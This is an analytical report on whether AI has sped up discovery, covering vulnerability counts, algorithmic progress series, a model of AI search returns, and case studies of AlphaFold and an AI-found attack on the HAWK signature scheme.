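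The same argument applies to Anthropic's figures. The company says that human review of code has become a bottleneck, as Amdahl's law would predict, and that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. A sceptic can point to the two-thirds it would have missed, and an enthusiast can reply that AI is already starting to remove the bottleneck.

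The participants still wanted better data, because companies disclose little and choose what to disclose. Anthropic reports merged code, while OpenAI reports days of agent labour and, according to *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026), a record number of experiments per active experimenter. Nobody can compare the two companies using these figures. Toner and colleagues found that new transparency rules in the European Union and California revealed little such information. They also warned that strict legal duties could backfire if companies' lawyers stop the informal sharing that some officials find useful.

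New data would be more decisive if each side said beforehand what it expected to see. If human review is a lasting bottleneck, the share of researchers' time spent checking AI's work should rise and stay high. If AI can take over the checking as well, that share should rise and then fall, with no increase in serious bugs. The time records and defect counts that Chan and colleagues propose could distinguish between these outcomes, if someone outside the companies could see them.

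## Has the overall rate of discovery changed?

If AI were taking over much of research, fields should be making discoveries faster, whatever companies say about their own staff. Researchers can test this by measuring the total rate of discovery, without deciding whether a person or a machine deserves the credit. But the total rate can also change for reasons unrelated to AI.

In August 2026 Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR published a review of every public series of this kind they could find. They counted any advance in public knowledge as a discovery, including a more efficient version of a known algorithm. For each series they looked for a change in slope around January 2026, when they thought AI's effects might first become visible. AI agents gathered and analysed the data, and Cunningham and Rush warn that some mistakes probably remain despite their checks.

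They found that the discovery of software vulnerabilities had accelerated sharply, but they found no clear acceleration in algorithms. Based on open-problem lists and paper counts, they judged that mathematics had probably accelerated somewhat.

### Software vulnerabilities

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use to break into a program or make it misbehave. Most publicly reported vulnerabilities get an entry in a shared catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Cunningham and Rush counted the entries for several widely used products, including cURL (a program for transferring data) and OpenSSL (a library that encrypts internet connections).

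| Product | All of 2025 | 2026, up to | Yearly rate compared with 2025 | Marked as found with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (24 June) | 8.3 times | 15 |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (5 August) | 10.9 times | 18, and possibly 9 more |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (4 August) | 2.8 times | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (11 August) | 2.5 times | 26 |

The last column is an unreliable measure of how much AI contributed. Microsoft's entries rarely mention AI, but the company told customers in July to expect more security fixes because AI was helping defenders find more problems. For cURL, 14 of the 15 AI labels are based on the finder's employer, an AI security company, rather than on a stated method.

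Without the entries with a known or suspected AI link, the yearly rate would still be over three times the 2025 total for OpenSSL and nearly five times for cURL. Either some researchers used AI without saying so, or people were also searching harder with older methods.

Many, but not all, of the new findings are minor. cURL published two vulnerabilities rated above "low" in 2025 and 14 in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI (2026) counted only high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities published by 21 established organisations, such as Apple, Microsoft and the Linux project. The total was about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July. The monthly record had been about 490 before April, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model could find and exploit vulnerabilities on its own. Epoch AI thinks that discovery has almost certainly become easier, but that greater interest in looking for bugs may explain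 part of the rise.

### New entries for old flaws

The CVE catalogue of software vulnerabilities can grow even when no one discovers new ones. In *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, Gamblin (2026) examined the 20,293 entries published from January to April 2026 and traced most of the unexpected growth to two organisations that assign CVE numbers. GitHub's advisory service published 4,313 entries, up from 785 in the same months of 2025, partly because it assigned numbers to flaws it had already listed elsewhere. The security company VulnCheck went from 26 entries to 837 by numbering vulnerabilities that no other organisation had claimed.

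How unexpected the growth was depends on which forecast is used. Gamblin puts the total 46% above a February forecast of 43,757 entries for the year, which he attributes to the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST). But Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026) reports that FIRST's median forecast was 59,427, with a 90% chance of a total between 30,012 and 117,673. Four months at the observed pace would lead to about 61,000 for the year, close to that median. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* gives FIRST's revised projection as about 66,000, which is 11% above the earlier median.

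The catalogue as a whole is therefore weak evidence of faster discovery, at least for early 2026. This objection does not apply to Epoch AI's figures, because the 21 organisations they cover exclude VulnCheck and include GitHub only for flaws in GitHub's own products.

### Vulnerabilities that attackers use

VulnCheck also tracks which vulnerabilities attackers have exploited. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the number of newly exploited vulnerabilities was 10% higher in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, while that of new CVE entries rose by 45%. Attackers exploited about 200 of the new vulnerabilities within 31 days of publication, close to VulnCheck's figures of 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025.

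Garrity also counted 1,061 vulnerabilities that researchers had discovered with AI's help. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same as the 1.4% for all vulnerabilities. The 1.3% may slightly understate the danger, because many of the AI-assisted discoveries were recent and attackers sometimes take months or years to exploit a flaw.

These figures are a good reason not to treat a 45% rise in reports as a 45% rise in danger. Participants in a July forum held by the CVE Program (2026) also stressed that more vulnerabilities do not automatically mean more risk. But exploitation is a poor test of whether discovery has accelerated. If a defender finds and fixes a flaw before attackers learn of it, the flaw may never appear on a list of exploited ones. Attackers may also already have all the flaws they need, so the discovery of more may not increase exploitation.

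### Vulnerabilities since August

The high rates continued after METR's review. In May, cURL's developers projected that they might publish 55 vulnerabilities by the end of 2026. By mid-September they had published 45 and had at least 20 more waiting, the project's founder, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *Daniel's week* for 18 September 2026. They published another 24 with the October release (*Daniel's week*, 16 October 2026) and listed 19 more for the release due on 9 December (*Daniel's week*, 5 December 2026). That would bring the total to 88, almost ten times the number for 2025.

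OpenSSL's developers patched about a dozen vulnerabilities in late September (Kovacs, 2026, *High-Severity Vulnerabilities Patched in OpenSSL, WolfSSL*) and 16 more on 1 December (Linuxiac, 2026, *OpenSSL 4.1.1 Released with Fixes for 16 Security Vulnerabilities*). Together with the 39 from METR's review, that makes about 67, or eleven times the 2025 total, even if there were no others in between.

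cURL's record also shows how easily people's decisions can distort a series. The developers were so overloaded that they refused all vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August, a break that Stenberg (2026) announced in *curl summer of bliss*. They feared an avalanche when they reopened, but *Daniel's week* for 8 August 2026 records only seven reports in the first week, one of them a confirmed vulnerability. A single customer or supplier of AI tools can matter just as much. Engineers at Aisle, a security company, found 35 cURL vulnerabilities in about a year, as Stenberg (2026) recounts in *A curl audit by Aisle*, and 18 of the 24 in the October release came from one Aisle audit.

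The rules have changed too. Since 26 October, researchers have had to report minor curl vulnerabilities in public instead of through a private service (Stenberg, 2026, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*). Reports are now harder to count, and the developers have become stricter about what qualifies as a vulnerability.

In November, Anthropic's free scanning service sent the curl project 45 supposed vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the project accepted five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Ordinary bugs therefore made up 80% of the batch, compared with about 43% of the reports curl had received earlier in the year. Some of the 36 would probably have counted as vulnerabilities under the old rules, so the 2026 total may understate the increase in what people are finding.

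### Algorithms

Cunningham and Rush collected seven series that measure algorithmic improvement on a fixed problem. Two concern integer programming, which means finding the best plan when some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of lorries to send on each route.

| Series | What improves | Recent record | Could it show a change by August 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | Strength of a chess program | About 50 rating points a year since 2013 | Yes |
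| nanoGPT | Time to train a small language model | Little progress from January to August 2025, regular progress since | Yes, but its earlier pace was uneven |
| CIFAR-10 | Time to train an image classifier | An AI system cut the record by about 23% | Only roughly |
| Gurobi | Speed of a commercial integer-programming solver | Gains of 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% in 2022–2025 | No, because it has one release a year |
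| MIPLIB | Best known solutions to a library of integer programs | Largest advances in 2019 and 2020 | Only roughly |
| Hutter Prize | Compression of a Wikipedia text | No new record since October 2023 | Hardly |
| Matrix multiplication | Proven limit on the number of operations needed | Six tiny improvements since 2010 | Hardly |

None of the seven clearly accelerated. This is weaker evidence against a change than it seems, because most of them could not have shown one so soon. The figures for Gurobi end in 2025, before the supposed break. For matrix multiplication, people found six improvements in about 14 years, so even if the rate had doubled in January 2026, there would still be a 58% chance of no new record by mid-August.

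The chess engine Stockfish provides the best evidence. A volunteer tests every version in 20,000 games against the same opponent on the same machine, which is enough to measure each version's strength to within about five rating points. If Stockfish had improved at twice its usual pace, it would have gained about 30 extra points by mid-August. Developers have credited a language model in only one change to the program, which made the code 0.6% faster.

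The nanoGPT contest is harder to interpret. Five of its records credit AI, and together they account for a small share of the progress. Cunningham and Rush acknowledge that when progress resumed in September 2025, contributors may also have used AI without saying so. If so, AI did speed up the contest, but a search for a break in January 2026 would misdate the change or miss it.

### Four explanations

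Cunningham and Rush suggest that fields may differ in how much people spend on AI, how hard the problems are for it, how much discoverers keep secret, and how good the data are. They hoped to test these explanations in a follow-up, but METR had not listed one among its *Notes* as of 22 November 2026.

Spending on finding and fixing vulnerabilities has been high. In April, Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of its Mythos model for this work. Markovic (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* that an unreleased OpenAI model built the exploits in a single run costing $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per exploit. Each exploit gives an attacker full control of a Linux computer, and the model also wrote a patch for each flaw.

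Early results suggest that spending more on algorithms does not bring large gains, though it should if money were the whole explanation. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks in which AI agents made about 10,000 training runs on a version of the nanoGPT contest, using about 14,000 hours on advanced chips. They cut the number of training steps by 2%, from 2,990 to 2,930. In METR's preliminary tests on nanoGPT, agents lost their cost advantage over people after at most about $3,000 of spending.

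These trials suggest that heavily optimised algorithms are hard for AI to improve, but the trials were much smaller than OpenAI's Linux run. A better comparison would use the same model and the same budgets in both fields, and measure what people could achieve with the same money. Stockfish would be a good test case because its tests are automatic and its long-term rate of improvement is known. If a well-funded AI effort made Stockfish improve much faster, a lack of spending had probably limited progress; otherwise, the difficulty of the problem would be a more likely explanation.

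Secrecy is a plausible explanation in the case of training methods, which AI companies have reason to hide from competitors. It is much less likely to explain Stockfish's steady pace, since volunteers develop the program in the open. AI companies could help settle the matter by giving an independent body dated records of their internal improvements, to be published once the records no longer have commercial value.

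Poor data could hide an acceleration in the slower series or exaggerate one in the vulnerability series, as the new entries for old flaws did. Researchers could check for exaggeration by recording when someone found each flaw, not just when its entry appeared. They could also add an artificial acceleration to past data and measure how long their method takes to detect it. For series with a new record every few years, this test would probably show that nobody can yet tell whether discovery has accelerated.

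The explanations can also reinforce each other. Companies may spend more on vulnerabilities because AI finds them easily, so a simple correlation between spending and discoveries would not show which came first.

### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty, who compare AI agents to robots that can pick only low-hanging apples, turn the comparison into an equation:

remaining = λ · e^(−*r*ₕ*x*ₕ − *r*ₐ*x*ₐ) + (1 − λ) · e^(−*r*ₕ*x*ₕ)

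Each apple is a possible improvement. People can reach all the apples, while agents can reach only a share λ. The amounts spent on people and agents are *x*ₕ and *x*ₐ, and *r*ₕ and *r*ₐ are the rates at which each finds the apples within reach. The first term is the amount left on the lower branches, which both people and agents can reach. The second is the amount left higher up, which only people can reach.

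Suppose people do nothing, agents can reach 40% of the improvements, and each campaign finds 90% of those still within reach. After three campaigns with the same model, a better model arrives that can reach 50%.

| Campaign | Within reach | Found this time | Found in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 36% | 36% |
| Second, same model | 40% | 3.6% | 39.6% |
| Third, same model | 40% | 0.36% | 39.96% |
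| Fourth, better model | 50% | 9.0% | 49.0% |

The second campaign costs as much as the first but finds a tenth as much. Running the same agents again is therefore very different from hiring a second team of researchers. An agent's measured ability also depends on earlier work, since even a good agent will look weak on a problem that similar agents have recently worked on.

### Jumps and slopes

Rearranging the equation shows what happens when people work too:

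remaining = e^(−*r*ₕ*x*ₕ) · (1 − λ + λ · e^(−*r*ₐ*x*ₐ))

Human work removes the same proportion of what is left, however much the agents have done. The agents' work multiplies the remainder by the factor in brackets, which cannot fall below 1 − λ.

Suppose people normally find 5% of the remaining improvements each year. The first AI campaign leaves 64% of them unfound, a point that people alone would have needed almost nine years to reach. The next year, people again find 5% of what is left, so the field is almost nine years ahead but isn't moving any faster. If AI had instead made every researcher twice as productive, people would find almost 10% of the remainder each year and the field's lead would keep growing, which would be a lasting slope change.

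A one-time jump in discoveries can look like a lasting increase in the rate of discovery if the results are published gradually. For example, a program might have 1,000 undiscovered flaws, of which people normally find about 5%, or 50, a year. If an AI campaign finds 360 in a weekend but the developers need a year to confirm and publish them all, they will publish about 34 flaws a month that year instead of four. A trend fitted to those months would show a much higher rate of discovery. After the developers clear the backlog, people will find about 5% of the remaining 640 flaws a year, or 32, which is fewer than before the campaign.

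A series of temporary jumps in discovery can also look like a lasting increase in the rate. Cunningham and Shetty expect progress to look fairly smooth in practice, because companies release models often, human discoveries create new openings for agents, and AI also helps people work faster. If each new model arrives before the gains from the last one have run out, the jumps merge into a higher average rate. That rate is real, but it would last only as long as new models kept extending what AI can do.

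Repeated searches of the same program can help distinguish the two. Anthropic's scanner sent cURL 45 supposed vulnerabilities in early November and 25 more a month later. If nothing else had changed, then under the model each scan found about 44% of what was still within reach, and around 30 findings remained for later scans. But cURL's code changed between the scans, Anthropic may have changed the AI model, and the developers had not yet assessed the second batch. A public record of repeated scans by the same AI model, with findings checked by the same rules, would be a much better test.

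The model also implies that AI's share of discoveries can fall even if AI has lost none of its ability. When agents are cheap and quick, the least costly plan is to use them first and switch to people once the agents' returns have fallen. A field that followed this plan would see a burst of AI discoveries and then mostly human ones.

### The difficulty of setting a baseline

To tell whether AI has accelerated discovery, researchers need to know what would have happened without it. Extending the past trend can give a misleading estimate, because a trend can stay steady even when the effort behind it changes greatly.

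*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) measured research productivity by dividing the growth rate of various technologies by the number of researchers working on them. The density of computer chips had doubled about every two years for decades, but keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the American economy as a whole, the paper found that research productivity had halved about every 13 years.

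If ideas are getting harder to find, AI could be preventing a slowdown, and so contributing to discovery even when a series shows no acceleration. Research productivity that halves every 13 years falls by about 5% a year, or roughly 3% between January and August 2026, which is far too little to hide a change like the one in vulnerabilities. Over ten years it would fall by about 41%, so a long comparison that ignored this decline could miss a substantial contribution from AI.

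The result also depends on how one measures an idea. Bloom and colleagues treat every doubling of chip density as the same amount of progress, although each doubling adds far more transistors than the last. Teresa Fort and colleagues challenged their conclusion about the wider economy in *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* in 2025. They studied 46 years of American companies' patent records and found that patents per researcher had risen, and that the link between patents and growth had been fairly stable. They attribute the weakness in growth mainly to other factors. Companies can file more patents without inventing more, so this does not refute Bloom and colleagues, but it does make a single baseline for the whole economy hard to defend.

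Measuring the quality of discoveries is no easier. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents for *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*. They assumed that when a paper changes its field, later researchers cite it and stop citing the work it built on. Their score for a paper is

CD = (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *c*)

where *a* is the number of later papers that cite only this paper, *b* is the number that cite both this paper and its sources, and *c* is the number that cite only its sources. If these numbers are 20, 10 and 70, the paper scores 0.1. A score of 1 means that it completely displaced earlier work, and −1 means that it only reinforced it. Between 1945 and 2010 the average score fell by more than 90% in every broad field of science.

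Critics attributed much of this fall to changes in citation habits and record-keeping. A paper with no recorded references scores 1 once anyone cites it, because *b* and *c* are both zero. In 2024 Vincent Holst and colleagues noted that such papers are more common among older records, often because the database omits their references, and reported that removing them eliminated most of the decline. Alexander Petersen and colleagues pointed out that as reference lists grow longer, later papers become more likely to cite a paper's sources, which lowers its score. Park, Leahey and Funk replied that the decline remains after adjusting for missing references, and the dispute is unresolved.

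Park and colleagues also found that the number of highly disruptive papers had stayed roughly constant while the total number of papers grew greatly. This could mean that science was becoming less productive, or that it was producing major advances at a steady rate along with more routine work. A surge of routine papers written with AI would lower the average disruptiveness again, even if major advances continued at the same rate.

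## How soon would each indicator have reported the same discovery?

To see how quickly each indicator responds to a single result, it helps to follow a few well-dated events through all of them. Four such events are AlphaFold 2's predictions of protein shapes, A-Lab's materials, the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, and an attack on the HAWK digital signature scheme. A discovery rate can't show this response time because it averages over many results.

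### AlphaFold 2

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which helps determine what it does. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. Since 1994, a contest called CASP has tested computer predictions every two years against structures that experimenters have solved but not yet released. The main score is roughly the percentage of amino acids that a prediction places close enough to their true positions. Assessors treat a score of 90 as equal to an experimental result.

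Winning average scores at CASP rarely exceeded 40 until 2016, according to Hill and Stein (2026) in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*. Google DeepMind's first AlphaFold reached nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 reached nearly 90 at CASP14, whose results came out at the end of November 2020.

Biologists couldn't use the system until July 2021, when DeepMind published the paper and code and put 365,000 predicted structures in a free database. A year later the database covered over 200 million proteins. In *AlphaFold two years on*, Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool (2024) of DeepMind report 1.34 million visitors to the database. They also found about 850 experimental structures, deposited by January 2023, that were linked to papers using AlphaFold. These structures are better evidence of use, since a visitor may only have been curious.

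Uptake continued to grow. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, link 20.5% of the structures deposited in 2024 to papers that cite AlphaFold 2. Adoption followed an S-shaped curve, and data up to late 2022 were enough to predict where it would level off. They tested this when they already knew the curve's shape, so a real forecast in 2022 would have been less certain.

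The effect on biology is harder to measure than the use. Hill and Stein found that biologists kept depositing experimental structures at almost the same rate through early 2024. A typical team deposits a structure 11 months after collecting the data and releases it five months later. This delay can't fully explain the steady rate, because by the end of the period over 60% of new deposits relied on data collected after the database opened.

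Biologists were using the predictions to help with experiments instead of replacing them. In X-ray crystallography, the most common experimental method for determining protein structures, researchers usually interpret their data by starting from the known structure of a similar protein. For some proteins, no similar structure is known. By early 2024, more than half of the teams that used this technique on such proteins and named a starting structure had taken it from AlphaFold.

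Hill and Stein also compared proteins that had no experimental structure before AlphaFold with proteins that did. Other basic research on the first group rose by 16% to 25% relative to the second, and the relative increase reached 35% to 40% by 2024. Early tests of possible drugs showed no similar shift, though those data are noisy and omit much of what companies do in private.

Other researchers drew different conclusions from the same archive of structures. In *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, Mohnen and Gans (2026) found that deposits rose by 41% for proteins that AlphaFold predicts confidently along their whole length, but first structures of unsolved proteins did not increase. Sun and colleagues found that the share of novel proteins, which had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, stopped falling.

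Some of this disagreement may be only apparent, because a 41% rise for well-predicted proteins need not raise the total if other proteins received less attention. But Mohnen and Gans also found fewer structures from new protein families, while Sun and colleagues found more novelty than expected from the old trend. More than five years after CASP14, biologists clearly use AlphaFold, but it is still uncertain whether it has drawn them towards unfamiliar proteins.

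Google DeepMind (2025) cites a study by the Innovation Growth Lab in which AlphaFold users submitted over 40% more novel structures. DeepMind calls the study independent, but the Innovation Growth Lab acknowledges DeepMind's support for it.

An indirect measure of use can even fall as use spreads. *The Role of AI in Facilitating Interdisciplinary Collaboration* (2025) tracked how often structural biologists worked with computer scientists. It found no significant effect from AlphaFold in 2020 and attributed this to slow publication, although a simpler explanation is that biologists didn't yet have AlphaFold 2. The effect then shrank from 2022 to 2024, probably because easier tools let biologists work without a computer scientist.

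In October 2024, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, 46 months after CASP14. *Could an AI ever win a Nobel prize?* (Grove, 2026) puts the time from launch to prize at two years, which is about right only if the launch was the expansion of the AlphaFold database in July 2022. Even 46 months is very fast for a Nobel. Omar Yaghi, a chemistry laureate, told Grove that AI won't shorten the usual wait much.

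### The attack on HAWK

A digital signature lets a computer check who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it. In 2022 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked cryptographers for new signature schemes that would resist attacks by quantum computers. One such scheme, HAWK, entered the competition in June 2023 and became one of nine third-round candidates in May 2026.

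HAWK's security depends on a lattice, a regular grid of points in a space with more than a thousand dimensions. The scheme disguises a simple lattice with a secret transformation, which an attacker has to recover. The cryptographers Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had shown that one extra symmetry of the lattice would let an attacker work in about half as many dimensions, which is far easier, but they didn't know of a usable symmetry in HAWK.

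Claude Mythos Preview found a cryptographic weakness. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes about 60 hours of work by a group of AI agents, at a cost of roughly $100,000. One agent dismissed the crucial idea as infeasible before another made it work. The supervising researcher knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on things like keeping track of ideas.

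In *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, Straznickas and Weis (2026) estimate that the attack reduces the number of operations needed to break HAWK-512, the smaller of the two proposed versions, from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸. This is a reduction by a factor of about four trillion, but 2¹⁰⁸ operations is still far more than any computer could do. The attack runs in a few hours against HAWK-256, a weakened version that the designers offered as a target.

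Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July. A cryptographer confirmed it on NIST's public mailing list that evening, according to the security company Qtonic Quantum (2026). The designers withdrew HAWK the next day.

According to HAWK's website, the obvious repairs would make the scheme uncompetitive. Compactness had been one of its main attractions. The larger version, HAWK-1024, would still be harder to break than HAWK-512 was supposed to be, but its public key and signature together take up 3,661 bytes, compared with 1,579 for HAWK-512.

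The blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) points out that the attack was easy to check because it came with working code, which anyone could run to see whether it recovered a key that signed messages. On the same day, Anthropic published a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Mythos had found that attack in about a week, also for roughly $100,000. But nobody can run it in full, because it requires encrypting 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct.

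HAWK had also been the subject of a false alarm. On 25 June, Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues (2026) posted *Cryptanalysis of HAWK*, which described a much faster attack that depended on four unproven assumptions. They were careful not to claim that HAWK was broken, and five days later they acknowledged a mistake that undermined the claimed speed. Anyone who had counted the paper as a successful attack would have correctly concluded that HAWK was weaker than people believed, but on the basis of a faulty analysis.

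It is not clear how much time AI saved. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) reports van Gent's view that only one modest step had been missing. A person reached similar results later in the week of the announcement. Anthropic had the attack in June, so AI was ahead by a month or more if that person worked independently. If the announcement helped, the later result is weak evidence of how long people would have taken alone.

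### The delays compared

A-Lab's article, which reported 41 "novel" materials, appeared on 29 November 2023, and its correction in January 2026. Levent Alpöge posted the Jacobian counterexample on 19 July 2026. Mathematicians had verified it by the next morning in London, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*. A computer-checked proof by Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, is dated 20 July.

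The table counts months from the first public report of each result, up to early December 2026.

| Indicator | AlphaFold 2 | A-Lab | Jacobian counterexample | HAWK attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 0 | No direct test | No direct test | 8 days before |
| Laboratory's own count | Not applicable | 0, later corrected | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Outside check | 0 | About 1 for criticism, 26 for the correction | Under 1 | Under 1 |
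| Paper or formal proof | 8 | 0 | Under 1 | Under 1 |
| Experts' list of problems or candidates | Not applicable | Not applicable | About 1 | Under 1 |
| Adoption | 26 at most | Not established | Not measured | Under 1 |
| Total discovery rate | No clear change by month 40 | No suitable series | Too few solutions to tell | No suitable series |
| Independent study of the effect | 64 | None | None | None |
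| Nobel Prize | 46 | None | No prize in this field | No prize in this field |

The benchmark in HAWK's column is CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 code-breaking tasks released on 20 July. The Hacker News (2026) reports that five models broke between 65% and 86% of the schemes in the benchmark's easier tier. These results showed that AI could do this kind of work eight days before the attack on HAWK became public, but Anthropic had found the attack weeks before the benchmark's release. Anthropic and HAWK's designers kept the attack confidential while they checked it, so the first public report came at least four weeks after the discovery.

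Papers did not always come before adoption. AlphaFold's paper came out before the system was widely used, but the HAWK paper appeared on the main public archive of cryptology research on 3 August, five days after the designers withdrew the scheme.

More surprisingly, the Nobel Prize came 18 months before Hill and Stein's study. Biologists had been using AlphaFold for years by then, but economists needed several years of data and then time to analyse them. An indicator's delay therefore includes both the time until the thing it measures changes and the time until somebody publishes the measurement, and better reporting can shorten only the second.

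### Late, wrong and blind indicators

Delays and errors need different remedies. The AlphaFold prize was correct when it came, so an observer only had to wait for it. A-Lab's immediate count was wrong about novelty, and waiting helped only because other chemists re-examined the data.

The count of experimental protein structures hardly changed after AlphaFold, a breakthrough that thousands of biologists used, and waiting longer would not necessarily have revealed its effect. AlphaFold changed how biologists solved structures and which proteins they studied, but a total doesn't show either change. A catalogue of software vulnerabilities would probably have missed the HAWK attack too, because the weakness was in a mathematical design that no product used.

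An observer who accepted every announcement would have heard of the discoveries first, but would also have accepted A-Lab's claim of novelty. Waiting for an outside check would have avoided that mistake, but delayed the news by about a day for the Jacobian counterexample, a few hours for HAWK and nearly a month for the AES attack. An observer who waited for a Nobel Prize would have made few mistakes, but would have learned of AlphaFold's importance almost four years late and would not yet have learned of the other discoveries.

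Waiting for a check therefore costs little for working code or a counterexample, but far more for a new material.

These four cases can't establish how often each indicator gives a false alarm. The table includes them because they were famous and well documented, which rules out discoveries that nobody announced. Even in a random sample, one seriously misleading announcement out of four would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 81%. The two results from July 2026 are also too recent to test the slower indicators.

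### Combining two signals

A second signal can reduce false alarms without a wait of decades, provided that it adds new information. Bayes' rule gives the size of the gain:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | real) / P(evidence | not real)

Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of claimed discoveries of some kind are real, which is odds of one to four, and that two indicators each respond to 80% of real discoveries and 20% of false ones. If one indicator responds, the odds rise fourfold to one to one, so the claim has a 50% chance of being real.

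If the second indicator responds as well, its value depends on where its information comes from:

| Evidence | Chance if the discovery is real | Chance if it is not | Resulting confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Two signals, the second always a copy | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Two signals, the second a copy half the time | 72% | 12% | 60% |
| Two independent signals | 64% | 4% | 80% |

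In the third row, the second indicator repeats the first indicator's result in half of all cases and is independent of it in the rest. For a real discovery, the chance that both respond is therefore 80% in the first half of cases and 64% in the other half, which averages to 72%.

Two indicators are independent if they don't tend to be wrong in the same way. A hundred news articles that repeat A-Lab's figure of 41 add no evidence to the original count. A CASP score and a later X-ray experiment are much closer to independent, because a crystallographer who starts from a wrong prediction will usually have trouble fitting it to new data.

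Qtonic Quantum also reports a weaker attack on HAWK that another researcher had produced with GPT-5.6, in a draft dated 17 July. The attack used different mathematics and a different company's model, so it was better evidence of a problem in the scheme than more coverage of Anthropic's announcement would have been.

The difference between 60% and 80% can change a decision. Suppose acting on a false alarm does three times as much harm as failing to act on a real discovery. Acting is then worthwhile only if the claim has more than a 75% chance of being real. Two signals pass that threshold if they are independent, but not if they share a source half the time.

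The most useful second signal is one that could disagree with the first, because signals that always agree can only increase confidence or leave it unchanged. Suppose confidence is 50% after one early signal, and outsiders then run a stricter check that 90% of real discoveries pass but only 5% of false ones do. A pass raises confidence to about 95%, and a failure lowers it to about 10%.

Forecasters should therefore pair an early measure with a later one that could contradict it, and decide beforehand what would count as a contradiction. A laboratory's count of new materials could remain provisional until outside chemists have analysed a random sample of the X-ray data. For AlphaFold, the early measure could be the rise in basic research on newly predicted proteins, and the later one could be the number of drug tests on those proteins. If that number has not risen by a date set in advance,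 such as 2030, forecasters should lower their estimates of how much AlphaFold has helped medicine.
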